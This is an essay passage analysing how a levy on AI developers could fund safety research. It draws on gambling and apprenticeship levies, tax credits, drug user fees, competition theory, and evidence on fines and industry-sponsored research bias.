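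Research funding grew proportionally more than treatment funding. Research receives 20 percent of the levy, which came to £22.1 million for 2025-26, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. GambleAware had spent only £3.8 million on research the year before. Some donations had gone directly to other bodies, including about £640,000 to the University of Liverpool, according to the Gambling Commission's *List of organisations for operator contributions*, so the increase was somewhat less than sixfold. The new money has funded a research centre, 19 partnerships and 32 quick reviews of existing evidence.

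The gambling levy has not ended arguments about the industry's influence. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* reports fierce criticism of the call for the research centre, which required partnerships with outside organisations and listed industry as a possible partner.

GambleAware's trustees decided in July 2025 to close the charity, and it shut in March 2026. Public bodies took over its work but did not take on all the organisations it had funded. The department in charge, DCMS, offered three months of bridging money from April 2026 to services that had relied on donations and failed to win levy grants, according to its *Gambling Levy Transition Fund*. GamCare won grants, including £4.0 million for prevention listed in the UK government's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding*. Its staff still fell from the equivalent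 of 241 full-time employees to 198, and it built up almost £16 million in reserves, partly because its new treatment contracts lasted only a year. Jordan Lea, founder of the group Deal Me Out, told SBC News (2026) that the closures could cause a "brain drain".

An AI safety non-profit with three months of reserves might not survive a similar gap. A legislature could reduce this risk by lending the research body its first year's budget and collecting the money from developers afterwards. The body could then make grants soon after the law passed, instead of a year after the levy began.

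### What employers did with the apprenticeship levy

The gambling levy gives companies no credit for their own spending. Britain's apprenticeship levy, which began in April 2017, charges large employers 0.5 percent of their payroll above £3 million but lets them draw the money back to pay for approved apprenticeship training. The levy was meant to increase training, but an employer could also recover its money by reclassifying training it already provided.

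The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported in 2019 that some employers had replaced graduate schemes in accountancy and advanced management courses with apprenticeships. The number of people starting apprenticeships fell 26 percent, from 509,400 in 2015-16 to 375,800 in 2017-18, though other rules changed at the same time, so the levy was not the only cause. EDSK, a think tank, estimated in 2020 that £1.2 billion had gone on relabelled courses and on low-wage jobs with little training. That estimate depends on a strict view of what an apprenticeship should be, but the auditors' examples are hard to dispute.

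Suppose an employer owes £1 million in levy and already spends £600,000 on management courses. If it converts the courses into apprenticeships, it recovers £600,000 from its levy account without training anyone new, leaving at most £400,000 for additional training. Safety research lacks even the official definition and list of approved standards that apprenticeships have.

### Credits, matching and baselines

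A credit would let a developer subtract its outside grants from its levy. The table shows the results for a company that used to give $30 million and owes a $50 million levy.

| Rule and response | Research the company funds directly | Cash levy | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit; the gift stops | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Full credit; the gift continues | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |
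| Half credit; the gift continues | $30 million | $35 million | $65 million |
| Full credit; a third of the "gift" is ordinary product work | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |

A full credit against the levy for grants preserves existing grants but does not increase the total. It mainly lets the company keep choosing who gets the money. A half credit is better, since each dollar of grants costs the company 50 cents and the research body loses only the other 50. But both give the company a reason to describe a software contract or a university recruitment programme as safety research. The levy board would have to inspect every claim and argue with companies that know far more about the work.

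The board could try to attract gifts by matching them. If it added a dollar of levy money to every dollar a company gave, a company giving $10 million would control $20 million of research, half of it paid for by a fund to which its rivals also contribute. A developer could pay a laboratory to make its coding agent more reliable, call this safety work and have the fund cover half the bill. The board could prevent this by choosing the projects itself, but many donors value being able to choose. InterGame's *Gambling charity may lose donations* cites sources inside GambleAware who said that Britain's four largest gambling companies planned to send a quarter of their contributions to projects of their own choosing.

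A legislature could instead forbid companies to spend less than before, but this would penalise those that had given more. If one developer gave $30 million last year and another gave nothing, the first would have to keep giving $30 million, while the second would owe nothing beyond the levy. Large gambling companies raised a similar objection when the government first proposed a separate levy category for the four largest. They argued that the category could penalise them for having chosen to give more, and the government dropped it. A company that expects a baseline would also have a reason to give less in the year that will set it.

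A fixed baseline would soon be a tiny share of revenue for companies growing as fast as the developers. At Anthropic's likely growth rate for 2026, a sum equal to 1 percent of revenue one year would be less than 0.1 percent the next. Tying the baseline to revenue would fix this, but would make it a second levy that the company could spend on itself.

Rules against displacement can also be relaxed when money is short. GambleAware could accept settlement payments only if they sped up its work and did not displace ordinary funding. It was awarded about £33.5 million on that basis in 2023. In April 2024, with donations uncertain, the Gambling Commission agreed that the charity could prioritise keeping existing programmes going. This was sensible, since the alternative was to cut services, but the extra money then replaced donations that had stopped.

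### A tax credit for safety research

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed rewarding research with a tax incentive, without imposing a levy. It wanted Congress to include the incentive in that year's budget reconciliation package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), but the final law did not include it. The group cited OpenAI's reportedly rushed safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 as an example of commercial pressure, and argued that the incentive would make the research cheaper for companies.

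Americans for Responsible Innovation's memo *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25 percent tax credit for qualifying research. To receive it, a company would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. The credit would expire after ten years. It is close to the reverse of a levy, because taxpayers would pay part of the developers' research costs. It is best suited to developers' internal research, which a levy would hardly support.

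Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $1 billion in income and $40 million in qualifying research, which earns a 25 percent credit of $10 million. Haykel also calls this $10 million the "tax-exempt portion", but exempting that much income from the 21 percent federal corporate tax would save the developer only $2.1 million, while a credit would save the full $10 million.

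The larger problem is that Haykel's example applies the credit to all the spending, not just the increase. If the company had spent $39 million the year before, an extra $1 million of research, or of existing engineering relabelled as research, would bring it $10 million. The eight qualifying areas include data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", and most AI companies could find $1 million of existing work that fits. A company could also alternate between spending $30 million and $50 million and collect $12.5 million every second year, while one that spent $40 million every year would get nothing.

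China has used a threshold of this kind, giving large tax cuts to companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of sales. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that relabelling accounted for about 24 percent of the research those companies reported. The American proposal's publication rule would make the worst abuses harder, since a company would have to show some findings. A credit for the increase alone would also help, because it would be worth only $250,000 in the example, which gives a company little reason to relabel other spending. But a company that raised its spending this year would then face a higher baseline next year, which weakens the incentive for honest companies too.

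A credit against income tax is also worth nothing to a developer that owes none. Haykel suggests making it refundable or letting companies sell it. With a refundable credit, the Treasury would send the developer a cheque, so the public would pay directly for a mistaken definition.

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) proposes combining credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI with rising tax penalties for companies that do not comply. The penalties would fund public research, giving it a source of money besides the taxpayer. That money would shrink as compliance improved and disappear if every developer complied, even though there would still be plenty to study.

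For a research levy, the British gambling rule is probably the best one to copy. Companies may give as much as they like but must still pay the full levy, so nobody has to decide whether a company's project was really about safety. Some companies will stop giving, but research still gains if the levy is several times larger than their outside grants.

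## Whether a levy would protect the largest developers

A developer with $70 billion in revenue might not mind a levy that hurt its smaller rivals more. The argument is that a levy raises developers' costs, which weigh more on small and new developers than on large ones, so fewer companies enter the market. Any levy raises costs, at least until the research pays off. Whether the rest of the argument holds depends on how large the levy is and how the law divides it among developers.

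### Shares and exemptions

Suppose six companies with combined revenue of $150 billion must fund a $20 million research budget. The largest has $70 billion in revenue and the smallest has $500 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $3.3 million. That is 0.67 percent of the smallest company's revenue and about 0.005 percent of the largest's, so the smallest pays a share of its revenue 140 times as large. If they pay in proportion to revenue, each company pays about 0.013 percent of its revenue.

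A legislature could also exempt small companies, for example those below the $500 million revenue threshold in New York and California law. Large companies would then bear the heavier burden, but a company that grew past the threshold would owe the levy on all its revenue. The table shows what the smallest company would owe just before and just after crossing the threshold.

| Rule | Smallest company at $499 million | Smallest company at $501 million | Largest company, once all six pay |
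|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.3 million | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Equal shares, with an exemption | $0 | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| Proportional shares | $67,000 | $67,000 | $9.3 million |
| Proportional shares, with an exemption | $0 | $67,000 | $9.3 million |
| Proportional shares of revenue above $500 million | $0 | $136 | $9.5 million |

Under the last rule, each company subtracts $500 million from its revenue before the agency works out the company's share. This removes the jump and costs the largest company only about $120,000 more.

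Faivre and Cen warn that a cutoff can lead companies to stay just below it. With a levy of 0.1 percent, a company whose revenue reached a $500 million cutoff would owe $500,000. If it keeps 20 percent of extra sales as profit, it would need another $2.5 million in sales to make up for the levy. A company whose revenue doubles every year grows by that much in less than three days, so few companies would limit their growth to avoid the levy.

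Companies might also avoid crossing the threshold for reasons other than the levy. According to Morrison Foerster, New York requires companies above its threshold to, among other things, publish a safety framework, review it every year, and provide a disclosure statement every two years. These duties probably cost more than a small levy, and smaller companies have fewer people to handle them. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are easier for small firms to handle because every firm already has accountants who can file a return.

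### The levy and the cost of a model

New York's first definition of a frontier model included a compute cost of more than $100 million. A $3.3 million share is at most 3.3 percent of that cost, and a proportional share of $67,000 is less than 0.1 percent. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A $3.3 million bill will not deter a company that can raise that much money.

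A newcomer without sales would owe nothing under a levy based only on revenue. Calculating the levy from the previous year's revenue would also help fast-growing companies.

The budget would have to be much larger to keep any developer out of the market. If six companies split $500 million equally, each would pay $83 million a year, nearly as much as the cheapest training run that met New York's original definition. Investors in a new developer would certainly take that cost into account. If the companies instead paid in proportion to revenue, the company with $500 million in revenue would pay $1.7 million.

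### What happened with drug fees

American drug regulation provides some evidence on how fees affect small companies, although the money pays mainly for reviewing drugs. In 2012 Congress required generic drug manufacturers to pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about $300 million a year, 70 percent of it through flat annual charges on factories. By 2017 an American factory that made finished generics owed $258,646 a year however much it produced, even if it made none of its approved drugs that year.

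*The generic drug user fee amendments* (Berndt, Conti and Murphy, 2018) concluded that generic drug user fees "erected barriers to entry" and gave established manufacturers an advantage from their size. *Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure* (Dong, Boehm and Zheng, 2017) reported that the ten largest companies held nearly half of all generic approvals but paid about 14 percent of the factory fees. The other companies therefore paid about six times as much in factory fees per approval. The law had no exemption for small businesses or first-time applicants.

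The number of registered factories fell by 11 percent between 2013 and 2017. The fees may have contributed, but Berndt and colleagues note that the industry was also changing for other reasons. The fees alone don't easily explain why the number of American factories fell by 20 percent and the number of foreign ones by 7 percent, since the foreign factories paid $15,000 a year more.

Factory closures also raised the bill for the remaining factories. The number of factories making finished drugs fell from 758 to 675, which alone would increase each remaining factory's share of a fixed total by 12 percent.

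Congress changed the fees in 2017, partly to make them easier on small manufacturers. A company with up to five approved generics now pays a tenth of the annual programme fee charged to a company with 20 or more. But its fee quadruples, to 40 percent of the full amount, when it gets a sixth approval.

Makers of new drugs pay higher fees, but the smallest companies can avoid some of them. An application with clinical data cost $4.68 million in fiscal year 2026, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page. The FDA can waive the fee for a small business's first application but charges for later ones. It granted small-business waivers equivalent to 24 full applications in 2023 and 10 in 2025, when companies paid for 68, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The report also lists 17 annual fees waived that year because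 payment would have been a barrier to innovation.

The agency sets its fees to reach a revenue target, so other applicants cover the cost of the waivers. If the small businesses behind the ten waived applications had paid in 2025, the agency could have raised the same total by charging about $3.8 million per application instead of $4.3 million. The report does not show how many of those businesses would have given up without a waiver.

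The generic-drug fees are a good reason to avoid equal shares, but the danger is probably smaller for AI. A fee of $258,646 is about 5 percent of revenue for a factory with $5 million in sales, while the equal share in the example above is 0.67 percent of revenue for the smallest developer.

### When a company gains from a charge it also pays

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, consider a large company surrounded by small competitors. If something raises the competitors' costs, they sell less, and the large company can increase its price or take some of their customers. In a price war, it would have to lose money first and hope to recover it later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival closes. The large company gains if

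rise in its average cost < w × rise in its rivals' marginal cost,

where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and

w = (1 − σ)ε / ((1 − σ)ε + η).

Here σ is the large company's market share, η is again the response of demand to price, and ε is the response of the rivals' supply to price. If σ = 0.6, ε = 2 and η = 1, then w = 0.44. With these values, a charge that adds $1 to the rivals' cost per unit benefits the large company if it adds less than 44 cents to the company's own cost per unit.

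If customers respond to price at all, w is less than 1. A levy that takes the same percentage from every company adds about the same amount to each one's cost per sale, so the large company loses from it. It loses more if the law exempts its small rivals.

A charge on training compute could have the opposite effect. Salop and Scheffman mention Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement in American mining, which raised costs more for small companies that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machines. New AI developers spend heavily on compute relative to their sales. If a newcomer spends $1 billion on training and sells $100 million of services, a 1 percent charge on training costs would take 10 percent of its revenue. The same charge would take 0.33 percent of the revenue of an established developer that spends $10 billion on training and sells $30 billion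 of services. A minimum payment based on development spending has the same problem, so its rate should be low. At 0.1 percent, the newcomer would pay $1 million.

Equal shares differ because they are a fixed cost, which does not depend on how much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak (2015) show in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a company can gain by raising everyone's fixed costs, even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more. Say three companies each earn $225 million before fixed costs of $200 million, leaving each with $25 million in profit. With only two companies, competition would be weaker and each would earn $400 million before fixed costs. If each of the three has to pay a new charge of $26 million, each loses $1 million. One leaves, and the other two then make a profit of $174 million each.

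Supporting a levy to drive out competitors works only if the levy is large enough to force one out of the market and the company supporting it is confident that it will survive. A $3.3 million share would force out only a developer that was already close to leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept operating despite much larger losses because investors expect profits later.

In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Coate and Kleit accept that raising rivals' costs can work in theory but call its practical uses "extremely limited". They examined two well-known cases and found that the facts did not fit the theory. A small proportional levy would be an especially poor way to raise rivals' costs.

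### Whether customers would pay

Developers could recover part of a levy by raising prices, and the share they recover is called the pass-through. In a competitive market, customers would pay the same share of a proportional levy as they do in Alston and colleagues' model of farm levies. A levy split equally among developers would not raise prices directly, because a company's bill would not depend on how much it sold. Prices could still rise if the charge drove out a competitor. An exemption limits pass-through, since a large developer that raises its price may lose customers to an exempt competitor.

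No known study has measured how much of a charge on AI models developers would pass on to customers, but a low rate would have little effect on companies that build products on those models. Suppose a start-up sells $100 million of coding tools a year and spends $50 million of that on a developer's model. Under a 0.1 percent levy, it would pay at most $50,000 more, if the developer passed on the full charge. If the same developer sold $100 million of competing tools, it would owe $100,000 on those sales, giving the start-up a slight advantage.

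The levy's effect would be hard to detect among other price changes. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 0.1 percent levy would cost the company about $17 million a quarter, a small fraction of the cost of its recent price cuts and discounts.

### Research that favours the payers

Large developers could gain more by influencing what the levy funds. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that wants it. A large developer might encourage research on a safety method it already uses, then ask regulators to require it. If the method cost $50 million a year, it would take 10 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.07 percent at one with $70 billion. The $50 million would be fifteen times what the smaller company would owe if the levy were divided into equal shares, and none of it would go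 to the research board.

No AI developers are known to have used a research fund in this way, and an expensive method may be the only one that works. The board should therefore ask researchers to report what a method costs at different scales and to test it on small models as well as large ones. It should also fund attempts to make effective methods cheaper. If levy payers sit on the board, a regulator should be wary of turning the board's findings into requirements without independent advice.

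Early access to results could also give the companies that pay the levy an advantage. A researcher who finds a way around several models' safeguards has good reason to tell the developers before publishing. If she tells only the companies that pay, they can fix their products while an exempt competitor remains exposed. The board could require researchers to notify every affected developer at the same time, whether or not it pays. When findings pose no security risk, the board could publish them to everyone at once.

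### What newcomers could gain

Public research could also make entry cheaper. Large developers have already built many of their own safety tests, while a new company has to build them, buy them or do without. If a new company needed $10 million of testing and free tools covered 40 percent of it, the company would save $4 million. That is more than its levy bill even under equal shares, and about 60 times its proportional share. A revenue levy would then make the largest developers pay for research that helps their future competitors.

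Drug standards provide some indirect evidence. *Association between US Pharmacopeia (USP) monograph standards, generic entry and prescription drug costs* examines 982 products approved in the United States since 1982. Drugs with a public quality standard had about 50 percent more generic manufacturers than drugs without one, after adjustment for sales volume, age and other factors. The standards may not have caused the difference. The study also found no link between having a standard and having at least one generic competitor, so public standards may help later generic entrants more than the first.

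Some AI safety tools cannot be fully public. A test of whether a model can help make a virus may contain dangerous information, and developers could train their models on the answers. The board would need to share such tests under secure conditions, and access should not depend on whether a company pays the levy or can afford an expensive facility.

Developers of open-weight models would often gain from a revenue levy, since they could use the research while paying little or nothing. Standards written for closed models are a greater threat to them. A developer cannot monitor every user of a model that runs on other people's computers, or withdraw the copies. This is a safety problem, so a rule that excludes open-weight models is not necessarily an attempt to protect closed ones. The board could fund work on safeguards that remain effective after someone downloads and retrains a model. Developers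 of closed models have less reason to support such work.

An exemption for all open-weight developers would be too broad, because some belong to very large groups such as Alibaba. New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. A levy could do the same and base any exemption for companies on their size, whether or not they release their weights.

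## Whether paying would confer legitimacy

A levy might also make a developer look more respectable, since the developer could tell customers and legislators that it had done its part by paying for safety research. People who distrust such arrangements worry that payment makes a dangerous activity look acceptable, weakens the case for stricter rules, and biases the research.

### Fines, prices and permission

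In 1984 the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a sanction, which punishes people for doing something forbidden, from a price, which people pay to do something permitted. The first worry is that a charge meant to express disapproval will come to function as a price.

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents had to collect their children by four in the afternoon. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six of the ten centres, chosen at random. Parents who came more than 10 minutes late owed 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, when a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After 12 weeks they removed the fine and kept counting for another four.

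| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine changed what parents believed would happen if they were late. Their contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would expel her child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. A second explanation is that parents stopped feeling guilty about keeping a teacher waiting once they were paying for her time.

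The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data, complaining that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers (quoted in *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan). *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. Late pick-ups rose again where there was a fine, most among the families that had been late most often before it.

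Other evidence suggests instead that fines can reduce lateness. In later survey experiments, people who imagined themselves as the parents said that a fine would make them more punctual, though they might behave differently in practice. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that the monthly average of late pick-ups at 32 centres in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 in 2012 to 96 in 2013, the first year of fines there. The study had no control group, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

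Deschamps and Pénin attribute the difference from Haifa to how Asnières designed its fine. Parents helped to draw it up. The town justified it by the trouble lateness caused the staff, and hardly mentioned the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in the most serious cases, so parents could not conclude that a small payment was the worst that could happen.

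A research levy differs from both fines because a developer would owe it no matter how carefully it behaved, so there is no forbidden act for the payment to excuse. The information effect could still occur if a legislature passed a levy and nothing else. A company that had worried about vague future penalties might decide that 0.1 percent of revenue was all the government would ever ask. Keeping heavier sanctions in the same statute, as the French town did, would make that conclusion less likely.

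Faivre and Cen mention a related objection to taxes in general, that firms may treat the tax as a fee and carry on with the harmful conduct as long as it stays profitable. They reply that this matters only if the tax is meant to change behaviour, since it raises money either way. This reply works for a research levy, whose purpose is to raise money, but only if nobody also presents the levy as a deterrent.

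None of these studies measured whether a charge makes an activity more acceptable to the general public. Governments have taxed cigarettes heavily for decades, and smoking has become much less respectable, which suggests that a charge need not have that effect. Polls on AI taxes do not answer the question either. Ramzanali cites two from 2026. In one, 64 percent of voters in American battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In the other, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers. As he describes them, neither poll covered safety research or what people would think of a developer that had paid.

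### Protection in return for payment

A company that pays may also ask for something in return. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, proposed such an exchange in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. He complained that American and Chinese companies train their models under permissive copyright rules while European developers face legal uncertainty. He suggested a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, wherever it is based. The money would go to a European fund for new content and the cultural sector.

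In return, according to AFP, the levy would "shield AI providers from liability for training on materials accessible on the web". Blick's *Arthur Mensch propose une taxe IA pour soutenir la culture* reports that Mistral's head of external affairs told AFP that developers would be able to train on the freely accessible web with legal security. Mistral had its own interest in this protection, because journalists had accused it a month earlier of training on *Harry Potter* and other copyrighted books. It replied that popular works are copied so often online that they are hard to exclude.

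The proposed rate is unclear. AFP's English report gives 1 to 1.5 percent of revenue and Blick gives 1 to 5 percent, although both cite the same executive. Even the higher figures could be cheap for the legal protection they would buy. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit by authors. At 1.5 percent, a company would need $100 billion in annual European revenue to owe that much in a year. The comparison is rough, since that case concerned pirated copies of books and the protection Mensch proposed would cover material on the open web.

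ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that Mensch wanted creators and AI companies to keep making deals for uses beyond training, but that the fund would not pay individual creators for their work. The people who lost the right to sue would therefore not necessarily receive the money. Torregano (2026), in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, reports that Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters, cautiously welcomed the proposal, while producers preferred voluntary licences.

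The European Parliament had already rejected a similar exchange on 10 March, ten days before Torregano's article. Its members voted 460 to 71 for a resolution that opposed giving AI providers a global training licence for a flat-rate payment (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*). The resolution isn't binding, but the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) also favours licensing and does not mention a levy.

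Some exchanges of this kind are reasonable. Several vaccine manufacturers left the American market because of lawsuits, and Congress now protects manufacturers from most such suits. Since 1988, an excise tax on vaccines, now 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented, has paid compensation to people injured by vaccines. An injured child's family gives up part of its right to sue and gets an easier route to compensation.

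A research levy would compensate nobody, so giving a developer legal protection in return for paying would reduce possible victims' legal recourse and offer them only a somewhat lower chance of being harmed. The payments would also be very small compared with the possible harm. At $68 million a year, Anthropic would need more than 200,000 years to pay the $16 trillion that Friedman cites as the cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

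Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, raises another difficulty with Mensch's idea by comparing it to the levies that some countries charge on printers. Every printer buyer pays, including those who never copy a protected work, and every AI provider would likewise pay regardless of what it trained on. A safety levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same share of their revenue, so payment would not show that a developer had been careful. A legislature could state in the statute that payment is not a licence, is not a defence in court and does not limit any regulator's powers.

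### What happened to the rules afterwards

Even without any formal bargain, a levy could weaken the case for regulation by making the problem appear to be under control. In experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked people about a carbon tax. Support for the tax fell when they also offered a much milder measure, enrolling households in green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when they told people how little the default would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. To limit a similar effect, a levy's supporters could say plainly how small $100 million is compared with the risk they want to reduce.

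California had a tobacco tax that funded research before it adopted stricter smoking rules. In 1988, voters approved an additional tax of 25 cents on every pack of cigarettes and reserved 5 percent of the proceeds for research on tobacco-related disease. Another share paid for health education, including advertisements that attacked the industry. In 1994, the legislature banned smoking in most enclosed workplaces. The tax may not have caused the ban, but it clearly didn't satisfy the people who wanted one. Britain likewise introduced a levy on gambling companies and a £5 limit on online slot-machine stakes in the same month.

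Google's experience in France is closer to what critics fear. In 2013 the government threatened to make Google pay newspapers for linking to their articles. Google instead set up a €60 million fund for digital publishing, which Torregano calls mainly defensive. France did not give publishers a legal right to payment until 2019, when it applied a new EU directive. The fund, which was voluntary and fixed in size, seems to have delayed such a law by about six years.

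The American tobacco settlement of 1998 had the subtler effect of giving states a financial interest in the tobacco companies' survival. The companies agreed to make annual payments to 46 states, in amounts that depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict, and the company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from many of those states, which had sued the industry only a few years earlier, then asked the court for a smaller bond.

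These cases suggest that whether paying confers legitimacy depends mostly on the terms of the payment and on who comes to rely on it. Google's fund took the place of a law that the government had been ready to pass. The California tax gave the company nothing in return and financed some of its opponents. The tobacco settlement gave states a reason to keep cigarette makers solvent. Fewer people would depend on an AI levy that funded only a research body, but they would be the experts whom legislators consult about AI.

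### Bias in research that an industry pays for

The tobacco industry also provides a notorious example of sponsored science. In January 1954 American cigarette companies promised, in a statement published in more than 400 newspapers, to support research into smoking and health. They set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, with a board of respected scientists to award its grants. Much of the money went to general biology that was unlikely to settle whether cigarettes cause cancer. Company lawyers bypassed the board to choose other projects. For decades the industry cited this research as proof that the question was still open.

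The council could serve the companies as well by funding sound research on harmless questions as by faking results. An AI research board could fail in the same way, by paying for excellent mathematics and never asking whether a particular model should be on sale.

Where the sponsored question did matter, authors' ties to the industry made a large difference to their conclusions. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the other 75.

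Drug trials provide a more typical estimate. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to have favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. If 50 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

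The standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as other trials on most of them, and better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). The bias probably comes from choices these checks miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would not be bias.

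In most of these trials, a company paid for a study of its own product. A levy could change that relationship. If payment is compulsory, a developer cannot threaten to stop paying after a bad result. An independent board chooses the questions and the researchers, so the company cannot pick a friendly laboratory or an easy test. Publication rights let researchers publish disappointing results that might otherwise be withheld. The drug-trial figures are therefore better seen as an estimate of what these safeguards should prevent than as a forecast for levy-funded research.

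The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that studies air pollution, is an encouraging example. It gets about half its core funding from vehicle and engine makers and half from the federal government. In the late 1990s it reanalysed two large studies that linked fine particles to early death, after industry groups had attacked them. Its report in 2000 confirmed the link, which strengthened the case for tighter limits, and the motor industry kept funding the institute.

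Compulsory money is also arguably cleaner than a gift. A researcher who accepts a developer's grant may feel some gratitude, and she knows that the company can choose someone else next time. She owes the company nothing for a levy, just as a police officer owes no favours to the taxpayers on his street. The developer can't present the payment as generosity either. On this view, a levy expresses companies' responsibility for the risks their products pose to other people, and they would owe the money even if they disliked every project it funded. This seems a good reason to prefer a levy to donations, provided that the companies get nothing else in return.

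Some conflicts of interest would remain even under a well-drafted levy. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some people who assess AI companies may have come from those companies and still own shares, which they usually cannot sell until a certain period has passed. Others may hope for a job at the company later. Neither problem depends on who pays for the research, so the board would need rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before grant-holders could join a developer they had studied.

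### An income that grows with the industry

A percentage levy also gives the research body a financial interest in the industry's sales, even if no company threatens it. Suppose the body collects $108 million a year from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of its studies leads a regulator to withdraw a model that earns a fifth of the two companies' revenue. The body would lose $21.6 million a year, enough to pay 54 researchers $400,000 each.

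Koivula and Tlaie count a similar link as an advantage of their voluntary fund, since contributions tied to capital spending would keep up with the pace of development. That is a fair point about workload, because more models need more testing, but a research body can have more work without having a stake in whether the models sell.

A financial interest of this kind doesn't always decide what people do. California's tobacco research programme lost income whenever smokers quit, yet it still funded research on helping them quit. Its purpose was written into law, and it was run by the University of California, which had many other sources of money. An AI safety institute funded entirely by the levy would be more exposed to the pressure to protect its income.

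A cost-recovery fee removes most of the problem, because withdrawing a model would change the share of the research budget each company pays but not the total.

This would not satisfy people who want development to stop, because they want what Cooter calls a sanction, and any levy is a price. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe, that the first serious failure would be the last, and that governments should therefore agree to halt development. For anyone who accepts this argument, a percentage levy is perverse because it supplies the most money when the danger is growing fastest and gives several hundred safety researchers a reason to hope that the industry does well. Developers could also cite those researchers whenever somebody proposed a halt.

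Their objection to a payment tied to growth is sound, and a fixed budget mostly addresses it. The rest of the disagreement is about whether development should continue at all, which no choice of levy base or rate can settle. Even a halt would require some research, for example on how governments could detect secret training runs. A legislature could require each developer to keep paying the levy for several years after it stops training, with payments based on its earlier revenue. The research body would then not have to oppose a halt to protect its budget.
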